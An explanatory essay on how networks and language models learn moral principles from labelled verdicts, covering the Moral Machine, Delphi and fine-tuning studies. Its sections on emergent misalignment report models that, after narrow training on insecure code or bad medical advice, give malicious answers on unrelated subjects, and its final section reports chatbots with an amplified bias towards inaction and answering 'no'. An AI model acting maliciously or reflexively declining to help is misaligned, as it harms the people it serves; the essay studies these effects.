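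A conventional statistical search that began with 1,562 features, including combinations of two or three inputs, did not find these principles and reached an accuracy of only about 0.759. A type such as "humans against animals" takes three words in English but depends on all 20 characters at once, so no combination of two or three inputs can express it. The researchers recognised it because they already had the concept. More recent work, including *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025), aims to automate parts of this process.

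### A ranking of characters

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters on Moral Machine decisions, then examined its internal workings. It correctly predicted 77.1% of held-out decisions, and a slightly larger version reached 77.5%.

They gave the network 20,000 artificial dilemmas and estimated how much the presence of each character changed the probability of sparing a group, adjusting for the sizes of the two groups:

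| Character | Effect on the probability of being spared |
|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | +0.12 |
| Baby in a stroller | +0.11 |
| Girl | +0.09 |
| Boy | +0.08 |
| Man or woman | −0.01 to −0.02 |
| Homeless person | −0.04 |
| Cat | −0.05 |
| Old woman | −0.06 |
| Criminal | −0.10 |

The figures are adjusted for group size, so the one for criminals means that a group with a criminal in it is less likely to be saved than a group of the same size without one. It does not mean that adding a criminal to a group counts against saving it. The figures are also averages, so they would not show whether a character's effect reversed with context, as the effect of distance did in Bench-Capon's hospital benefit.

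Nobody gave the network this ranking, so it is a good example of an implicit principle. It resembles the visitors' preferences: they most often spared the same top four characters and least often spared dogs, criminals and cats.

The ranking may also not match any individual's. Awad and colleagues found that the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than elsewhere, and the preference for humans over pets was much weaker in a group of mostly Latin American countries. The network's inputs do not include the visitor's country, so it could only learn a blend of preferences from different countries.

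### The search for a moral score

Goel and colleagues then asked whether the network computes something like a moral score for each side. They worked out a weight for each character from the network's choices between pairs of characters, and added up the weights on each side of real dilemmas. The network chose the side with the higher score 92.1% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have matched the score 77.7% of the time. This is the direct comparison that (b) calls for, and a simple additive rule does well.

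To test reading (c), that the network represents the rule internally and relies on it, the researchers used circuit probing, a method from Lepori, Serre and Pavlick's *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023). The method searches for a small set of neurons whose output separates cases by some variable, in this case which side has the higher score. The researchers then checked whether a simple classifier could predict that variable from the neurons' output, and switched the neurons off to see how the network's behaviour changed.

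Goel and colleagues found that the classifier could identify the side with the higher score with an accuracy of 0.956 from 45 of the 256 neurons in the second layer. Yet switching those neurons off reduced the network's agreement with the score only from 92.1% to 90.8%. Goel and colleagues calculate that this drop is 8.3% of the margin between the network's agreement and the 77.7% baseline. Switching off 45 random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected neurons do contribute something.

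The results were much clearer when Lepori and colleagues used the method on a network that had learned two arithmetic tasks with one step in common. Switching off the neurons for the shared step destroyed performance on both tasks. Switching off the neurons for a step used in only one task destroyed performance on that task but left some on the other intact. A comparable result for the moral score would have been strong evidence for (c).

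The score may still account for more than 8.3% of what the network does, because the 45 neurons add their output to a signal that already carries information from earlier in the network, possibly including the score. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) shows a similar problem in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking brackets. After Jiang deleted the direction of activity that a probe had used to read a variable, a newly trained probe could read the variable just as well from what was left. Deleting the information more thoroughly harmed the networks' performance far more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) adds that some components are backups that matter only once the main component is gone, so switching off one component at a time can make a backup look irrelevant.

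The high decoding accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems. The score agrees with the network's own verdict 92.1% of the time, and the 45 neurons are close to the output, so the classifier may have been reading the verdict instead of the score. Guarini's finding about his hidden units had the same weakness. The cases in which the score and the verdict disagree, about 8%, would help distinguish the two. A stronger test would be to raise one side's score artificially and see whether the verdict changes accordingly.

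Goel and colleagues also report that the network's bias against criminals arises mainly in the first layer and its preference for humans over animals in the second. They suggest that changing one component of the first layer could reduce the bias against criminals. They found that this bias correlates with the network's attention weights, which control how much each part of the input influences the others, but the correlation does not show that changing the component would work.

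The designers also built part of the structure into the network. Each input specifies a character, how many of that character there are, and which side they are on, because the designers assumed that moral judgment can be reduced to these things. They averaged the network's answers over both orders of the two groups, so that swapping the groups could not change the verdict. The network still had to learn from the visitors' decisions that criminals rank low, but it did not have to learn that a dilemma consists of two groups of countable individuals. A network that reads ordinary descriptions has to learn this too, and may not form an additive score at all.

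## What language models generalise from narrow sets of examples

The networks trained on Moral Machine decisions learned only from dilemmas. A language model has learned from novels, court reports, sermons and arguments about lying before anyone fine-tunes it on moral verdicts. It may therefore already represent the principle behind a set of verdicts. If it does, a few hundred examples need only select that principle from those the model has learned.

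There is some evidence that models hold moral concepts of this kind. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which simple classifiers could detect categories such as care and loyalty in models' internal activity, which suggests that models can learn moral concepts from ordinary text without labelled judgments. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports six such classifiers, one for each category in a psychological theory of morality. The directions of activity that these classifiers picked out overlapped somewhat, so the models seem to represent the six categories as related but distinct. These findings don't show whether the models' verdicts depend on those directions, and the same question arose about the Moral Machine network's moral score.

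Selecting a principle that a model can already represent can take far fewer examples than building one from nothing. Suppose a model can represent a million moral outlooks. If each verdict ruled out half of those remaining, 20 verdicts would be enough to single out one, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Real verdicts would seldom rule out that many. For example, the mechanic who lies about the brakes is in the wrong under almost every outlook, so that verdict would rule out hardly any. Bench-Capon's networks had to build their rule from nothing, and after 2,400 cases they still ignored two of its six conditions.

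### Old bird names

An experiment unrelated to morals gives a clear example of selection. Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 208 examples in which it was asked to name a bird species and gave a name used in the 19th century but not today. Afterwards the model responded as if it were the 19th century, even in conversations that were not about birds. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38.

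The researchers explain this with probabilities. Suppose that a model with a modern outlook would give an archaic name 1% of the time, and one with a 19th-century outlook 50% of the time. Five archaic names then favour the 19th-century outlook by a factor of 50^5, or about 310 million. But a model that adopted the 19th-century outlook only when asked about birds would fit the examples equally well. If the model's earlier training had made the broad outlook ten times as probable as the birds-only one, it would still be ten times as probable after all 208 examples.

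Betley and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 adopted a broad 19th-century outlook because its training text includes many speakers from that period but none who sound that way only when naming birds. They acknowledge that this is speculative, and that explaining a result afterwards is easier than predicting it. The explanation also treats fine-tuning as probabilistic updating, which it only roughly resembles.

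### Narrow and general solutions

Some of the same researchers had earlier found a more worrying case by accident. They fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The models could have learned only to write flawed code and otherwise behaved normally. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the interests of the people a model is supposed to serve.

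In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) trained models to learn only the narrow lesson, to find out why models learn the general one instead. In early runs, ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. They tried mixing in good advice on other subjects, but the model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. When they diluted the bad advice enough to eliminate general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so it had hardly learned the task.

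What worked was a penalty on changes in the model's behaviour elsewhere. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. One common form is

D = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the original model's probability for each possible answer and q is the fine-tuned model's. If the original model gives "permissible" a probability of 0.9 and "wrong" 0.1, and fine-tuning leaves these alone, D is 0. If fine-tuning changes them to 0.5 each, D is 0.37, and if it swaps them, D is 1.76. Training then minimises

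L = L_medical + λD_other

Here L_medical is the usual loss on the medical examples, D_other is the divergence on questions about other subjects, such as finance, and λ is the weight given to that divergence. With this penalty, models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The models can therefore represent a narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning does not produce it.

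The researchers compared the two solutions in three set-ups, which ranged from a single list of numbers added to the model's activity at one layer to a larger set of extra weights. They measured efficiency by how low the loss on the medical examples could go for a given size of change to the model. The general solution reached a lower loss, and typically needed a smaller change to do so. To measure stability, they mixed random noise into the learned change x:

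x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

The noise y is perpendicular to x, and ε sets how much of it to add. With ε = 0.6, for example, 0.8 of the original change remains. At every noise level they tried, the noise raised the narrow solution's loss more than the general solution's. When they took models that had learned the narrow solution and kept training them without the penalty, the models returned to the general solution.

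This is good evidence of an inductive bias, because both solutions came from the same medical examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and likewise found no strong example of a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere.

It is less clear why the general solution fits the medical examples better, since both solutions should produce bad medical advice. Cross-entropy may be part of the reason, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a narrow model gives the target answer a probability of 0.95 in nine cases out of ten, but fails to recognise the tenth as medical and gives it 0.02. Its average loss is 0.44. A general model that always gives the target 0.7 has a loss of 0.36, although it gives the target a lower probability on average. However, language models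 are good at recognising medical questions, so such failures should be rare.

The earlier training text may also make the general solution easier to learn. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a pattern of activity that pushes GPT-4o towards misalignment. Before the model was fine-tuned, this pattern responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) links similar patterns in four other models to stories about villains and domination in a collection of web text. A model trained on many such stories has already learned to imitate villains, but it has probably not learned to imitate a character who is malicious about medicine and kind about everything else.

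A similar bias could affect moral verdicts. If every training case concerned a doctor's lie, a model could learn either "lies are wrong" or "lies by doctors are wrong". The first idea is far more common in ordinary text and would probably be easier to learn. The narrow rule would also be harder to learn than the experiments' success rates suggest. When Soligo and colleagues set the penalty too low, some models gave no misaligned answers at first but became generally misaligned once the researchers scaled up the learned change. These models had learned the general solution, but too weakly for ordinary testing to reveal it.

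### How far the spread reaches

Calling this solution "general" may be an overstatement. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity before fine-tuning and used it to measure how far each new prompt was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the models gave less malicious answers to prompts that were further away, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation describes averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the relation was strongest, so distance must predict individual answers less well. Still, a gradual decline is roughly what the gradient-overlap formula predicts, if prompts that produce similar activity also tend to depend on the same weights.

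Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping the content the same. Data written as computer code produced less misalignment than data written as advice, with an average drop of 52.5%. They also dispute Soligo and colleagues' claim that models trained on different harmful datasets end up with the same internal direction of misalignment. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 would mean identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples appeared to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers.

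So a model may be able to learn several broad generalisations from harmful data, and even the format of the data can affect which one it learns. That would make it hard to predict which moral principle a model will learn from the content of the verdicts alone.

How much a trained behaviour spreads to other subjects is somewhat more predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and then tested them on others. The more often a model showed the behaviour on the training subject, the more often it did so on other subjects, and for each pair of subjects the relation was roughly the same across models. Flattery was about as common on other subjects as on the training subject. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights reduced the spread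 mainly by making the model learn less, but training only the last few layers did reduce the spread of unsafe answers.

How widely a model applies a trained behaviour also depends on the instructions it receives during training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned models to show one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 standing instructions. Models trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" also did so under many other instructions. The further an instruction moved the model's internal activity from its usual state, the more the behaviour tended to stay confined to that instruction (correlation 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for another). A model that learned moral verdicts under the instruction "You are a strict Victorian judge" might therefore not apply them in an ordinary conversation.

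### Slanted answers about economics

Bad medical advice and insecure code are harmful in themselves, but Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used answers that a reasonable economist could defend. They wrote three sets of answers to 200 economics questions in dry academic prose. One set favoured free markets and low taxes, one favoured redistribution, and one was balanced. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and asked each resulting model about subjects absent from the training data.

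An ungraded copy of GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). To check that the results did not depend on this judge, the researchers also had the models choose between a right-leaning and a left-leaning option. The first three columns below show the change in score after each kind of training, and the last two show how often the models chose the left-leaning option.

| Subject | Right-slanted | Left-slanted | Balanced | Left-leaning choices after right-slanted training | Left-leaning choices after left-slanted training |
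|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 | 26% | 100% |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 | 20% | 89% |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 | 15% | 76% |
| Moral questions | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 | 20% | 88% |

The models' moral choices changed even though the training answers were all about economics. Their answers to control questions about hobbies and practical skills barely changed. The effect was smaller in Gemma-3, a Google model, where the average change was −0.04 after right-slanted training and +0.09 after left-slanted training.

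Graham and colleagues then put five training examples into the original model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Left-slanted examples moved its answers to moral questions by +0.15, as much as fine-tuning did in the same comparison. Right-slanted examples had no effect, whereas right-slanted fine-tuning moved the answers by −0.17. The left-slanted result looks like selection, since five examples were enough to bring out an outlook the model already had. The right-slanted outlook took fine-tuning to bring out, perhaps because GPT-4.1 leans left to begin with.

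These results do not show that the models learned a political principle. One model, trained on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music, moved to the right on personal relationships (−0.19) but to the left on the environment (+0.08). On a poster about the work, Graham and colleagues say that the models seem to adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing, and that the mechanism is unknown. Some of the effect may come from the words "left" and "right". When asked literally whether to turn left or right, the original model chose right 44.5% of the time, the right-slanted model 49% and the left-slanted model 36%. Choices between east and west did not change.

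People may also guess wrongly about which outlook a dataset will bring out. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, expected a model fine-tuned to prefer coastal teams to become more liberal and one fine-tuned to prefer Southern teams to become more conservative. Both models' political beliefs differed greatly from the original model's, but they usually changed in similar ways, with no clear liberal or conservative bias.

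### Replies written from an ethical theory

An experiment by Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, comes closer to learning a moral principle. They wrote four short "constitutions". The first based moral judgments on consequences, the second on duties that hold whatever the consequences, and the third on the virtues. The fourth required the model to be subordinate to humans. A large model revised replies to harmful requests to fit one of these constitutions. The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model on the requests and revised replies, without the constitution.

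Each model learned from 1,000 examples, half of them about safety. In the narrow versions, the safety examples were either all about harassment or all about illegal acts. These models still became safer on other subjects, and they tended to endorse the ethical beliefs in the constitution on which their training replies were based. For example, the narrowly trained consequentialist model agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty.

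The model had recovered something like the written principle that shaped its training replies, which were all about one subject. But a reply can state much of the principle in words. If a model declines to help with a theft and explains that the shopkeeper would lose money, a model trained on that reply can learn the consequentialist reason directly, which it could not do from the verdict "wrong" alone.

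### Verdicts that change with the question

If a model's verdicts all came from one stable principle, they should stay the same when only the wording or format of the question changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits to the story changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of disagreement from asking a model again (4% to 13%). Retelling the story from a different point of view, or without the forum's usual phrases, changed 24.3%. When the researchers varied the instructions, for instance by asking for the explanation before the verdict, verdicts under different structured instructions agreed only 67.6% of the time.

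That last figure probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers balanced the sample so that nobody seemed to be at fault in a quarter of the cases, and verdicts on those cases were the least stable.

Unstable verdicts are also compatible with stable moral weights. Suppose a model adds up the considerations to get a score, converts the score into a probability as in the example of the two lies, and answers "wrong" if the probability is above 0.5. If a change of format lowers every score by 0.4, a case with a score of 0.2 falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and the verdict changes. A case with a score of 3 falls only from 0.95 to 0.93. This would explain why most changes occurred in ambiguous cases. Even so, an accurate rule for this model's verdicts would have to mention the format of the question, which is morally irrelevant.

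Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how changes to the situation itself affect the moral judgments of 22 models. They used dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule might do some good, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then emphasised the benefits, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the hostages the model's own family. Most of these changes made models between 5 and 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people, the same kinds of change shifted human choices by 8 to 12 points. This is evidence against the models following an exceptionless rule such as "never kill", but contributory standards predict such shifts whenever the added fact counts in favour of the act.

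A model's verdicts can also differ from its choices. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, asked models which option was right in a situation and, separately, had them choose as if they were in it. In one in five of the selected scenarios, one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, chose the option it had judged wrong. Three other models showed no such gap, and the difference depended on how their developers had trained them after the initial training on text. So a principle that describes a model's verdicts may not describe what the model would do.

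Nobody had fine-tuned the models in these three studies on verdicts from a single rule. The results are evidence that released models do not already follow one stable principle, but such fine-tuning might make their verdicts more uniform.

### Reasoning that earned a reward

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a model on moral dilemmas and found that the training carried over to new ones. They used 680 dilemmas on which people disagree. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, worked through each dilemma as a utilitarian, as a believer in moral duties and as a virtue ethicist, writing out its reasoning before choosing an action. An and Du then trained a small model, Qwen-3-4B, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that were highly rewarded in training. On new dilemmas, the model's alignment score rose by 0.757 after utilitarian training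 and by 0.450 after training in moral duties.

These scores do not measure the share of decisions that changed. They compare the three theories using the formula

score = e^(s/τ) / Σ e^(s′/τ)

where s is the rate at which the model's choices match one theory, the sum covers all three theories, and τ controls how strongly the formula magnifies differences. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the model's choices match each theory 60% of the time, so that each score is 0.33. If the utilitarian rate rises to 90% and the others fall to 50%, the utilitarian score becomes 0.96. A gain of 30 percentage points in matching decisions then appears as a gain of 0.63.

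An and Du rewarded the model both for choosing the action that the theory favoured and for reasoning in the way the theory prescribes. A utilitarian, for example, asks which action produces the most good. The training rewarded the model for stating a principle, so it did not have to work out an unstated one from verdicts. The result still shows that a small model can learn to apply a stated way of reasoning to dilemmas it has not seen.

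Other papers draw a stronger conclusion. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) cites MoralReason as showing that models need a different training objective to acquire moral reasoning and not just its vocabulary. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) says that models trained only on final decisions tend to make brittle judgments. Both claims may be true, but establishing them would require training the same model on the same dilemmas with a reward for the decision alone. *Consistency Is Not Validity* also reports that rewarding arguments can make a model's moral decisions more consistent without making them better.

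### From advice to moral verdicts

The experiments with harmful advice and slanted answers show that narrow training can change a model's moral choices on subjects the training did not cover. Training on bare verdicts might have a weaker effect, for two reasons.

Verdicts contain much less information than the economics answers. Two hundred economics answers of roughly 150 words each come to about 30,000 words, with arguments and a recognisable tone. Tone made a difference, since the shift on moral questions shrank from −0.15 to −0.10 when Graham and colleagues rewrote the right-slanted answers in the style of a chatbot. Two hundred verdicts of "wrong" or "permissible" contain at most 200 bits. That could still be enough to select one of a million outlooks, but only if the outlooks disagree about the cases.

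The model would also predict most moral verdicts correctly before being trained on them. If it already gives "wrong" a probability of 0.99 for the mechanic's lie, the gap between label and prediction is only 0.01, so training on that verdict changes almost nothing. In a dataset of bad medical advice, by contrast, nearly every example differs from the model's normal output. With ordinary verdicts, the model would learn mostly from the few that differ from its predictions, and it might memorise those as exceptions instead of changing how it judges other cases.

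The closest evidence is the GPT-4o experiment described earlier, in which models learned attribute weights from choices alone. It does not show whether a model that learned a rule from one kind of moral case would apply it to other kinds.

An experiment could test this with lies told in hospitals. Researchers would label one set of cases by a familiar rule, "a lie is wrong unless it protects someone from harm", and another by an unfamiliar rule of similar length, "a lie is wrong unless it is in writing". They would fine-tune some copies of a model on the one-word verdicts alone, and others on the same verdicts with a sentence of reasoning. Copies trained on random verdicts would show how much fine-tuning changes a model regardless of the labels. The researchers would then ask every copy, in several question formats, about lies in offices and courtrooms and about broken promises. They could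 also train a copy with a KL penalty that confines the rule to hospitals, and compare its efficiency and stability with those of the unrestricted copies.

If the copies trained on bare verdicts applied both rules outside hospitals, whatever the format, this would be strong evidence that a language model can extract a general principle from verdicts alone. If they applied only the familiar rule there, training on the verdicts would probably have selected a principle the model had already learned from text. If copies trained without the sentence of reasoning applied neither rule outside hospitals, the results on harmful advice and slanted answers would be a poor guide to what models learn from moral verdicts.

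## How a learned principle preserves systematic error

Annotators, the people who label cases for training, make mistakes. Some errors are random, meaning that they don't depend on anything in the case, as when an annotator misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button. Others are systematic, meaning that they depend on some feature of the case. If most annotators excuse an act more readily when its victim is homeless, their verdicts contain a systematic error. Training on enough verdicts largely removes random errors, but a network learns a systematic error just as it learns any other pattern in the verdicts.

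### Two sets of mistaken labels

Suppose annotators label 10,000 cases. In 2,000 of them, a business such as a café turns away a homeless customer who has the money to pay. Suppose this is always wrong, but the annotators label 1,600 of these cases "permissible". The other 8,000 cases don't involve a homeless person, and the annotators label them correctly.

If nothing in the descriptions distinguishes the 1,600 cases from the 400 that the annotators judged correctly, the network will give all 2,000 roughly the same probability p of being permissible. Its average cross-entropy loss on them is

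L(p) = −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

The average cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.50, when the network gives "permissible" a probability of p = 0.8. At p = 0.2, which would produce the correct verdicts, the loss is 1.33. Training therefore moves the network towards 0.8, and because 0.8 is above 0.5, its verdict is "permissible" in all 2,000 cases.

Now suppose that the annotators have no prejudice but are careless, and mislabel a random 20% of all 10,000 cases. In any large group of similar cases, about four labels in five are correct. The same calculation now gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.8, so the network gets every case right. These are the results if the network learns everything else perfectly:

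| | Prejudiced labels | Careless labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Cases the network judges correctly | 80% | 100% |
| Network's agreement with the labels | 96% | 80% |
| A perfect judge's agreement with the labels | 84% | 80% |

The network trained on prejudiced labels misjudges 100% of the cases about homeless customers, although the annotators misjudged only 80% of them. The same process can also correct errors. If the annotators had misjudged only 900 of the 2,000 cases, or 45%, most of the labels would have been correct and the network would have got all 2,000 right.

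Repeating the annotators' error raises a network's score on held-out tests, because the same annotators label the held-out cases. The prejudiced network would score 96% and a perfect judge 84%, so a developer comparing them would choose the network. The network trained on careless labels judges every case correctly but scores only 80% when tested against careless labels.

The error rate rises from 80% to 100% only if the network treats the 2,000 cases alike. If the annotators judged correctly whenever the homeless person was a child, the network could learn that exception. A large network might also memorise the 400 correct labels, though it would still misjudge new cases of the same kind. A language model that chooses its answers at random, according to their probabilities, would misjudge about 80% of the cases, as the annotators did.

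Random errors cancel out only if there are enough cases. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong and the training data include five cases of a given kind, most of the five labels will be wrong about 6% of the time. With 25 cases, this falls to about 0.04%. With only one case, like the one about the conjoined twins, it is 20%.

Adding annotators would not remove a prejudice that most of them share. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) mentions, without taking a position, an argument that combining many people's moral judgments might bring us closer to moral truth, just as averaging many guesses about the number of marbles in a jar brings us closer to the real number. Suppose individual guesses typically miss by about 200 at random, and the jar's thick glass also makes everyone guess 100 too high. Averaging 10,000 guesses reduces the random error to about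 2 (200/√10,000), but the average is still about 100 too high.

### The same mistake as a written rule

An explicit principle, such as "A business may turn away homeless customers", could contain the same mistake. Applied strictly, it gives the wrong verdict in the same 2,000 cases as the network. But its wording gives some idea of which cases it covers. It does not cover hospitals, and people can argue about whether it covers a student who sleeps on friends' sofas. The network's error extends to whatever cases overlap with the training cases in its weights, and nobody chose that boundary. The error might affect any man in a dirty coat, or it might not affect a man described as "a rough sleeper".

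People who apply a written rule can make exceptions when the result is plainly unjust, though the Social Security office in Toulmin's story made none. The annotators' 400 correct verdicts are exceptions of this kind. The network discards them unless they share a feature it can detect, so it behaves more like a strict official than like the annotators.

The largest difference between a written rule and one a network has learned is whether anyone notices the error. A person who reads the written rule can object before anybody applies it, but the network's rule appears in no document, and a score of 96% gives nobody a reason to look for it. A written rule can also hide a prejudice. "Customers must be presentable" does not mention homelessness, and someone would have to count whom it excludes to discover its effect. Finding the network's error takes the same sort of count. The advantage of writing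 a principle down therefore depends partly on how candidly it is worded.

### Whether learned errors stay local

A particularist could reply that this comparison is unfair to learning from cases. A false principle produces errors wherever it applies, but someone who judges case by case and excuses the café owner for turning away a homeless customer has made a mistake only about cafés. According to holism about reasons, the customer's homelessness could affect her verdict about the café but make no difference when a hospital turns away a homeless patient. If networks learn as she does, their errors should not spread to other kinds of cases.

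Researchers could test this by training two copies of a network on the same cases, one with the annotators' mistaken labels about businesses and the other with correct labels. Homeless people would appear only in the training cases about businesses. The researchers would then give both copies pairs of cases about hospitals, schools and courts that differ only in whether the person is homeless. If the first copy misjudged the businesses but gave the same verdicts as the second everywhere else, the particularist would be right. If it also excused the hospital, the error would have spread beyond businesses.

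Experiments on language models suggest that errors can spread beyond the topic of the training data, but with limits. Training GPT-4.1 on slanted answers about economics changed its moral choices, but Li and colleagues found that the effects of harmful training data weakened as prompts became less similar to it. Errors in verdicts given without reasons may spread less.

### Delphi's training and its biases

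Delphi is one of the largest attempts to teach a network morality from ordinary people's verdicts. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the journal version of their work. They fine-tuned a language model with 11 billion parameters on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. The judgments came mostly from educated white Americans working online. Delphi learned, for instance, that helping a friend is good but that helping a friend spread fake news is bad.

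Delphi seems to have needed few examples to reach most of its accuracy. With 0.1% of the training data, or about 1,700 judgments, it already predicted 86.9% of held-out judgments correctly. This suggests that training partly selected moral views that the model had already learned from text.

Trained on all the data, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments on 92.8% of unseen cases, while GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, matched them on 79.5% without examples in its prompt. Jiang and colleagues take this to suggest that language models need explicit moral teaching. But the test favours a model that shares the crowdworkers' mistakes, so the result is better evidence that Delphi predicts their judgments well than that it judges well. In the café example, too, a perfect judge scored 12 points below the prejudiced network.

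The researchers knew that a system of this kind could learn its annotators' prejudices. They had based their method on the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for common patterns in many people's moral judgments. Rawls later held that such judgments may contain widespread prejudice, so principles of justice must also correct them.

To measure Delphi's prejudices, Jiang and colleagues took 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and combined each with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group has every right and counted any disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. If its errors had been random, the rate would have been similar for every kind of group, but Jiang and colleagues report large differences:

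| Kind of group | "Have the right" | "Should have the right" |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 6.07% | 1.21% |
| Continent of origin | 2.96% | 0% |
| Country of origin | 1.81% | 0.16% |
| Gender | 0% | 0% |
| All statements | 1.30% | 0.19% |

The second column suggests that many of the errors in the first were not prejudice. "Poor people have the right to own property" can be read as a description of the world, and Delphi may have been denying that poor people have this right in practice. The errors that remained after the wording changed are better evidence of prejudice. They included errors about homeless people and people from North Korea, which the researchers attribute to prejudices in the data. The researchers acknowledge that some errors may come from misunderstanding the language. Delphi also denied rights to wealthy people.

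The annotators did not judge the 8,094 statements that Delphi judged, so the results do not show whether Delphi exaggerated or softened their prejudices. Some of the errors could also come from the text Delphi was trained on before it was trained on moral verdicts. The Moral Machine network was less likely to spare a group that included a homeless person, and it could have learned this only from people's decisions because it had no earlier training on text.

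A network can make systematic errors even when every label is correct. When asked about eating with your left hand in India, Delphi answered "it's normal". That would be correct in the United States, where the annotators lived, but many people in India consider eating with the left hand unclean. The training data probably contained too few cases from other countries for the network to learn where American manners don't apply.

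Other errors look local, and it is hard to see any principle behind them. Delphi labelled practising the drums "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30. It labelled torturing a cat "cruel" if done in secret but "okay" if others don't see it. These errors do little to support particularism, though, because a good judge who attends to each case would not make them either.

Delphi judged genocide to be wrong, but "okay" if it creates jobs. Jiang and colleagues explain that a phrase that usually accompanies good acts sometimes reverses the verdict on a bad one. If that happened here, Delphi had learned a contributory standard in favour of creating jobs and gave it far too much weight. Researchers could check this by adding "if it creates jobs" to descriptions of fifty different wrongs and counting how many verdicts change.

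### Two biases in chatbots' moral advice

A language model can also acquire a systematic error that people do not share. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared the moral choices of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with those of 285 Americans. Their preprint, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, describes the 22 realistic dilemmas they used. Some set a person's own interests against the common good, and others the benefits of an act against a moral rule.

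The models had a strong omission bias, a preference for doing nothing. People have this bias too, but the models' was larger. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose to help others about half the time, whether or not helping required action. The models also chose to help about half the time when it required action. But when they could help by carrying on as before, for example by staying in a job they hated but that benefited many people, they chose to help 99.25% of the time.

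The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A model might answer "no" when asked whether you should leave an important call to help a roommate with a serious problem, and "no" again when asked whether you should stay on the call. On everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. If the inconsistency had been random, the models would have answered "yes" to both versions about as often as "no" to both.

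To find out where these biases came from, the researchers compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the version fine-tuned as a chatbot had both biases. The version trained only on text had neither, and nor did a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Since fine-tuning did not always produce the biases, something about the chatbot training probably caused them.

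Developers often fine-tune chatbots using people's ratings of their replies. The raters may have preferred cautious advice, which often means saying "no" or leaving things as they are. A model could then learn to favour the word "no" itself, just as the network trained on two lies learned to count a friend's involvement against an act. This explanation is speculative, and the comparison covers only one family of models.

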